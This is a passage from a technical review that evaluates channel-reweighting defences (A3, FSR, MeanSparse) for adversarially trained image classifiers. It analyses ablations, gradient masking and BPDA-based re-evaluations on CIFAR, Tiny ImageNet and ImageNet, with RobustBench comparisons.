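| Network and dataset | FSR, AT | FSR, TRADES | FSR, MART | A3, AT | A3, TRADES | A3, MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | +1.64 | +0.52 | +0.28 | +3.00 | +2.29 | +1.41 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | +0.68 | +0.30 | +0.83 | +3.10 | +1.76 | +2.05 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | +0.18 | −0.33 | −0.69 | +1.83 | +2.93 | +2.04 |
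| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | +0.62 | +0.75 | +0.64 | +3.44 | +2.08 | +2.08 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | −1.42 | +0.71 | −1.80 | +3.98 | +0.95 | +4.26 |
| WideResNet-34-10, Tiny ImageNet | +0.49 | +0.19 | +0.20 | +1.64 | +0.87 | +1.38 |

A3 improved accuracy in every setting, by 2.28 points on average. FSR lost accuracy in four settings and gained only 0.21 points on average. FTA2C lost accuracy in seven settings but gained in all six that used TRADES, for an average gain of 0.13 points. On Tiny ImageNet, the plain ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training reached 16.42%, compared with 16.60% for FSR, 15.30% for FTA2C and 18.25% for A3.

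On Tiny ImageNet with WideResNet-34-10, EMFF, a module that combines features from several layers, had higher AutoAttack accuracy than A3, by 0.92 points with TRADES and 0.66 with MART. The claim that A3 has the highest AutoAttack accuracy throughout is therefore slightly too strong.

The 2026 study's FSR results conflict with those of Kim and colleagues even without AutoAttack. For ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, Kim and colleagues reported gains of 1.68 points with standard adversarial training, 2.02 with TRADES and 2.53 with MART under the worst of the weaker attacks. By the same measure, the 2026 study found changes of +0.03, −0.74 and −0.90. Both teams used 100 epochs and the same learning-rate schedule. With standard adversarial training and TRADES, FSR's clean accuracy was almost 4 points lower in the 2026 study, which may not have reproduced the module's training faithfully. The original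 gains could also have depended on favourable runs. Both teams' results support a benefit from FSR on CIFAR-10, but its benefit elsewhere is uncertain.

### Switching A3 off after training

In the most informative ablation, Gonçalves and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with A3 on CIFAR-10 and then changed only what the module did at test time. The first row of the table is a separate network without A3.

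| Output at test time | Clean, % | FGSM, % | PGD-20, % | CW, % | AutoAttack, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 85.04 | 56.96 | 49.12 | 48.19 | 44.28 |
| A3, attenuated (normal use) | 84.37 | 62.43 | 58.66 | 52.33 | 47.28 |
| A3 switched off | 85.11 | 57.78 | 51.56 | 51.62 | 46.72 |
| A3, amplified | 84.16 | 56.20 | 50.38 | 50.69 | 45.92 |
| Selected channels removed | 85.04 | 57.19 | 51.02 | 51.22 | 46.55 |
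| Only selected channels kept | 32.40 | 20.85 | 19.65 | 16.34 | 15.13 |

With A3 switched off, AutoAttack accuracy is still 2.44 points above the plain network, so only 0.56 points of A3's 3.00-point gain depend on rescaling at test time. But under PGD-20, A3 gains 9.54 points, and 7.10 of them disappear when the module is switched off.

Even the amplified output, which the ranking loss pushes towards mistakes, is 1.64 points more robust than the plain network. All these versions share the same trained layers, so most of the gain in robustness must come from those layers.

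Changes to the design support this conclusion. Gonçalves and colleagues tried eight formulas for the scaling factor, including linear, quadratic and exponential ones. AutoAttack accuracy ranged only from 46.13% to 47.28%, while PGD-20 accuracy ranged from 51.50% to 58.66%. They chose the logarithmic formula, which beat the linear one by 6.71 points under PGD-20 but only 0.43 under AutoAttack. AutoAttack accuracy was still 47.02% when they moved A3 from the last block to the first, where its mask has only 4,096 weights (64 × 64).

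The result of the switch-off test may not carry over to larger networks, because the team reports the test only for ResNet-18 and the details of the mask seem to matter more in the larger network they tried, WideResNet-34-10. Replacing the smooth mask with a hard threshold cut the AutoAttack gain from 3.44 to 1.64 points on that network, but only from 3.00 to 2.55 on ResNet-18.

### What the training losses contribute

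If the gain is mostly in the trained layers, the extra losses are a likely cause. Removing the contrastive loss lowered accuracy under AutoAttack to 46.70%, and removing the ranking loss lowered it to 45.41%, so both losses help, but the ranking loss helps more.

The comparison between attenuated and amplified outputs accounts for only part of the ranking loss's benefit. Replacing L_rank with a second copy of the ordinary cross-entropy loss on attacked images gave 46.73% AutoAttack accuracy, which keeps 2.45 of the 3.00 points. With standard adversarial training, this replacement only doubles the weight of the main loss relative to the contrastive loss.

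Without any added module, ResNet-18 trained with TRADES reached 46.98% under AutoAttack and 84.02% on clean images. A3 with standard adversarial training was only 0.30 points better under attack. Much of what A3 adds to standard adversarial training may therefore come from training the network to give similar outputs on clean and attacked images, which TRADES already does. This can't explain the whole gain, because A3 also raised the accuracy of TRADES by 2.29 points. On WideResNet-34-10, A3 with standard adversarial training beat plain TRADES by the same margin.

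The experiments lack a control in which a plain ResNet-18 is trained with the contrastive and ranking losses but no learned mask. Multiplying all channels by one fixed factor could produce its amplified output. If this network reached about 46.7%, most of the gain would not require the mask. Otherwise, the module would matter during training even though the network hardly needs it afterwards.

### Why the gain is so much larger under PGD

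Switching A3 from off to attenuated raises accuracy by 7.10 points under PGD-20 and 4.65 under FGSM, but by only 0.71 under CW and 0.56 under AutoAttack. PGD-20 and FGSM use the cross-entropy loss. CW is an iterative gradient attack like PGD-20, but it uses a different loss. The large gain therefore depends on the attack's loss function, which is a sign of gradient masking.

The gap between PGD-20 and AutoAttack accuracy gives the same impression. It is 4.84 points for both the plain network and the network with A3 switched off, but 11.38 points with A3 active. So with A3 active, for at least 11% of all test images, AutoAttack found an adversarial example and PGD-20 did not. A3 widened this gap in 16 of the 18 settings, by 0.25 to more than 6 points.

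Suppressing the selected channels is probably not what stops PGD. When f is above 0.5, attenuation weakens these channels relative to the others but does not remove them. PGD-20 accuracy was 51.56% with the channels untouched and 51.02% with them removed, so weakening them should also give about 51%, not 58.66%.

The more likely cause is the reduction in overall scale. In ResNet-18, A3 sits just before the final pooling and linear layer, so shrinking all its channels brings the class scores closer together. Consistent with this, the average confidence on images misclassified under PGD-100 was 63.77% for the plain network, 87.23% for the amplified output and 43.78% for the attenuated one.

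Low confidence can weaken a cross-entropy attack without making the gradient vanish. Take three classes with scores of 6, 4 and 0, the first being correct. The cross-entropy gradient pushes the second class up 55 times as hard as the third, so the attack concentrates on the closest competitor. If the module shrinks the scores to 1.5, 1 and 0, the ratio falls to 2.7, and much of the gradient goes toward raising a class that is unlikely to overtake the correct one. An attacker can also raise the loss by flattening the scores further without changing the predicted class. CW and AutoAttack's DLR loss avoid both problems because they depend on the gaps between the leading scores.

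Random noise is another possible cause. Kim and colleagues state that they fix the Gumbel noise at test time, but Gonçalves and colleagues do not say whether they do. If the noise varied, a channel with a score of 1 would be selected in only 73% of passes, and attacks would need to average gradients over several passes. But removing the selected channels relies on the same mask and shows no unusual gain under PGD, so noise is a weaker explanation than scale.

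FSR shows little of this effect. In the 2026 comparison, FSR lost 1.75 points between the most damaging of the weaker attacks and AutoAttack, nearly the same as the plain network's 1.77, while A3 lost 3.76. FSR's gain is smaller than A3's but depends less on the choice of attack.

### The teams' own checks for gradient masking

Gonçalves and colleagues conclude from three checks that A3 does not rely on gradient masking. Accuracy fell as they increased the number of PGD steps from 1 to 200, and as they increased the perturbation budget from 2/255 to 64/255. When they ran AutoAttack's four attacks separately, the black-box Square Attack was weaker than the three white-box attacks. Kim and colleagues made similar checks on FSR and added an attack with no limit on the perturbation, which reduced accuracy to zero.

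The first two checks can't detect the problem in A3. Extra steps don't help much if the loss gives the attack a poor direction, and CAS passed the budget check before it lost to the plain network under AutoAttack. The Square Attack result is better evidence because it makes severe masking, like that in k-winners-take-all, unlikely. It also supports treating A3's AutoAttack gain as real, even though the PGD gain is inflated.

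Neither paper reports an attack designed for its module. For A3, one would be easy to build from the switch-off test. The attacker would generate adversarial examples with the module off, where cross-entropy attacks work normally, and then test them on the complete network. An image would count as robust only if the complete network classified it correctly under both these examples and the usual AutoAttack. This could only lower the 47.28%, and a drop of more than half a point would eliminate the small remaining benefit of rescaling at test time.

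## MeanSparse: removing small variations in each channel after training

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) adds an operator to a finished, adversarially trained network that replaces values close to a channel's mean with the mean itself. The operator plays no part in training, so any effect must come from its use at test time, whereas A3 kept most of its gain even when it was switched off after training. Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse raised robust accuracy by 1 to 2 points on CIFAR and by about 1 point on ImageNet, but an attack designed to get around the operator later removed the whole gain.

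### The operator

Each channel has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which stay fixed once the network is in use. For an activation a in that channel, the operator computes

output = μ, if |a − μ| ≤ α·σ

output = a, otherwise.

The number α sets the width of the flat region around the mean. The method is called MeanSparse because it is equivalent to subtracting the mean, setting small remainders to zero (which makes the result sparse), and adding the mean back.

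Suppose a channel has μ = 1 and σ = 2, and α = 0.25. The threshold is then 0.5, so every value between 0.5 and 1.5 becomes 1. The table shows what the operator does to four invented values, before and after an attack that raises each by 0.2.

| Value before attack | Output | Value after attack | Output | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
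| 1.4 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |

The operator erases the attack's effect on the second value and triples it on the third, which crosses the edge of the flat region.

Channel reweighting preserves the proportions between the values in a channel, whereas MeanSparse treats each value according to its distance from a mean that is the same for every image. MeanSparse doesn't rank channels or estimate which ones matter to a class. If an attack strongly activates a channel that counts against the correct class, CIFS is meant to suppress the channel, but MeanSparse leaves its large values unchanged.

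### Adding it to a trained network

Amini and colleagues freeze the trained weights, run the training images through the network once to obtain each channel's mean and standard deviation σ, and place the operator next to the activation functions. All channels share the same α, but the threshold still differs between channels because σ does. In networks with SE blocks, they do not add the operator to the small layers inside the block.

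The team chose α by comparing clean and robust accuracy over a range of values. At α = 0 the network is unchanged, and a very large α would replace every activation with its channel's mean, removing all information about the image. The useful settings in between flatten many values with little loss of clean accuracy. If a channel's values followed a normal distribution, α = 0.25 would flatten about 20% of them and α = 0.5 about 38%.

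The base network and the MeanSparse version have nearly the same capacity, because they share the same learned weights and MeanSparse adds only two stored statistics per channel and one shared setting. Random variation between training runs can't affect the comparison, because both versions come from a single run. Few other tests of channel modules control for both capacity and training variation. The remaining confound is the strength of the attack, which differs between the two versions because only the MeanSparse version contains a flat region.

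### Gains under AutoAttack

The table gives accuracy before and after adding MeanSparse. The CIFAR figures come from RobustBench, and Amini and colleagues reported the ImageNet gain. The perturbation budget is 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Base network | Dataset | Clean, % | AutoAttack, % | Gain under AutoAttack, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 93.68 → 93.60 | 73.71 → 75.28 | 1.57 |
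| RaWRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 93.27 → 93.24 | 71.07 → 72.08 | 1.01 |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 75.22 → 75.13 | 42.67 → 44.78 | 2.11 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 78.02 → 77.92 | 58.48 → 59.64 | 1.16 |

RaWRN-70-16, the large wide residual network of Peng and colleagues, contains SE blocks. ConvNeXt-L is a large modern convolutional network. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.10 points, which supports the claim that small variations around the mean contribute little to recognizing ordinary images.

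On ImageNet, MeanSparse improved ConvNeXt-L by 1.16 points to 59.64%, a gain between the two on CIFAR-10. The abstract of *MeanSparse* compares this result with the previous record of 59.56%, but the 0.08-point difference understates the gain because that record belonged to another network, the transformer Swin-L.

The gains are also similar as a share of the images that the networks misclassify only when attacked. Without MeanSparse, ConvNeXt-L classified 19.5% of all images correctly before AutoAttack but incorrectly after it, and MeanSparse appeared to prevent about 6% of these errors. The shares were 8% and 5% for the two CIFAR-10 networks and 6% for the CIFAR-100 network, so the benefit under AutoAttack doesn't seem to depend much on the dataset.

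### How the flat region affects an attack

Inside the flat region, the output is constant, so the derivative is zero. A gradient attack gets no gradient through any activation there, even one so close to the edge that a tiny change would make the output jump. With α = 0.25 and normally distributed values, about a fifth of the activations at each operator would block the gradient. The rest still pass it on, so the attack has a usable but incomplete gradient. K-winners-take-all, an earlier defence that keeps only the largest activations, also has hard cut-offs but obstructs gradient attacks more.

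The jumps also weaken the argument that flattening removes the attacker's influence. Take the channel from the example, with values spread evenly between −1 and 3, and an attack that raises all of them by 0.2. Of these values, 20% don't change at the output, 70% change by 0.2 and 10% jump by an average of 0.6. The average change is

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.2,

exactly as it would be without the operator. MeanSparse has only concentrated the change in fewer values. It would reduce the average change if most values clustered well inside the flat region, where few are close enough to an edge to jump. Whether real channels look like this matters more than the width of the region, and an attacker can also choose which values to push over the edge, provided the attack has a gradient that points to them.

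Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the operator masks gradients. They checked their results with the black-box Square Attack and a version of PGD adapted to the operator, and neither changed their conclusion that MeanSparse improves robustness.

Square Attack is a weak check for a gain of this size. On the plain network of Mądry and colleagues, it left accuracy 9 points higher than the full AutoAttack. It can expose a defence that depends entirely on masking, but it can easily miss masking that adds only 2 or 3 points. The adapted PGD is better suited to this test, but it has the same limits as ordinary PGD.

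### Results with an approximate gradient

The standard method for attacking a network that contains an operator with a useless derivative is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real network forward, so it succeeds only if the real network makes a mistake, but it replaces the operator with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For MeanSparse, the natural choice is the identity function, which lets the gradient pass through the flat region unchanged. This approximation is good because the operator never moves a value by more than α·σ.

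RobustBench lists such a result for both CIFAR-10 networks, using AutoAttack's two versions of adaptive PGD with BPDA, but doesn't name the evaluator. The attack cut accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10% for the WRN-94-16 version and from 72.08% to 68.94% for the RaWRN-70-16 version. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench reports a drop from 44.78% to 42.25% under the same attack.

The next table compares the lowest robust accuracy listed for each base network with the lowest listed for its MeanSparse version. It includes three more pairs from a copy of RobustBench's model list, dated February 28, 2026, on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. In the L2 row, the budget limits the overall (Euclidean) length of the perturbation to 0.5 instead of limiting each colour value.

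| Base network | Dataset | Base, % | With MeanSparse, % | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 73.10 | −0.61 |
| RaWRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 68.94 | −2.13 |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10, L2 | 84.97 | 84.33 | −0.64 |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 42.25 | −0.41 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 58.48 | 58.22 | −0.26 |
| Swin-L | ImageNet | 59.56 | 58.92 | −0.64 |

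The copied list doesn't include the attack used for the L2 and ImageNet figures. Its CIFAR-100 figure is the one obtained with BPDA, so the others probably are too.

All six networks are slightly less robust with MeanSparse than without it. The comparison is fair to MeanSparse, because the base networks have no flat region and ordinary adaptive PGD already uses their correct gradient. The base networks may have been tested against fewer kinds of attack, and another attack might lower their scores too. But for ordinary networks on the CIFAR-10 list, attacks beyond AutoAttack have lowered accuracy by at most 0.13 points. The smallest difference in the table is 0.26 points, twice as much, although that is only 13 of the 5,000 images that RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

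The evidence for a real loss is therefore good for RaWRN-70-16, where the difference is 213 of 10,000 images, and weaker for ConvNeXt-L. There is no sign of a gain anywhere. The difference between CIFAR and ImageNet is also less interesting, since it is now only a difference in the size of a small loss.

RaWRN-70-16 lost far more than the plain WRN-94-16. Its SE blocks may be one reason. They compute their weights from channel averages, so activations that jump at the edge of a flat region can also change the weights of entire channels. But the two networks also differ in size, activation function and training data, and they may have used different values of α. Running the same attack with the SE weights fixed at their clean-image values would show whether the blocks contribute.

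Another entry on the CIFAR-10 list, a defence based on neural ordinary differential equations, has a similar history. It also builds on an existing robust network, and it scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, compared with 66.58% for its base. Adversarial examples transferred from the base network then helped to cut its accuracy to 64.20%, below the base's own 66.56%. This transfer test takes little compute and needs no knowledge of the module for any module attached to a finished network, because the attacker already has a version of the network with the same weights and a clean gradient.

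### Channel modules on RobustBench

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard ranks networks by their lowest known robust accuracy. In the copy of April 2, 2026, the plain WRN-94-16 is first and its MeanSparse version second, while RaWRN-70-16 is fourth and its MeanSparse version seventh. On CIFAR-100, in the copy of April 3, a MeanSparse network is second, directly behind its base. In the February list for ImageNet, the MeanSparse versions of Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L are third and sixth, each directly or almost directly below its base. The MeanSparse versions rank this high because their base networks were already at or near the top without the operator.

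RaWRN-70-16 is the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 network with channel reweighting. Its closest comparison is the fifth-placed entry, a plain WRN-70-16 whose training also used 50 million synthetic images:

| Network | Clean, % | AutoAttack, % |
|---|---|---|
| Plain WRN-70-16 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| RaWRN-70-16, with SE | 93.27 | 71.07 |

The 0.38-point gain comes from the whole design of Peng and colleagues, which includes SE along with other changes. It is about as small as the gains their changes brought to smaller networks trained with TRADES. Plain networks trained with 300 million synthetic images rank above both networks, so more data and a larger network helped more than a channel module.

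WideResNet-A4, by Huang and colleagues, who proposed residual SE, is 14th with 65.79%. ResNeSt-152, whose blocks compute attention weights over groups of channels, is 22nd with 62.79%. The researchers who trained ResNeSt-152 also trained a WideResNet-34-10, which reached 60.27%. Both models used 10 million synthetic images, but the 2.52-point difference can't be credited to channel attention alone, because the architectures differ in most other ways too.

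CAS, CIFS, FSR and A3 have no entry on either CIFAR list, so their reported results lack the outside scrutiny that exposed the problem with MeanSparse. MeanSparse's AutoAttack gains were as large as most of theirs.
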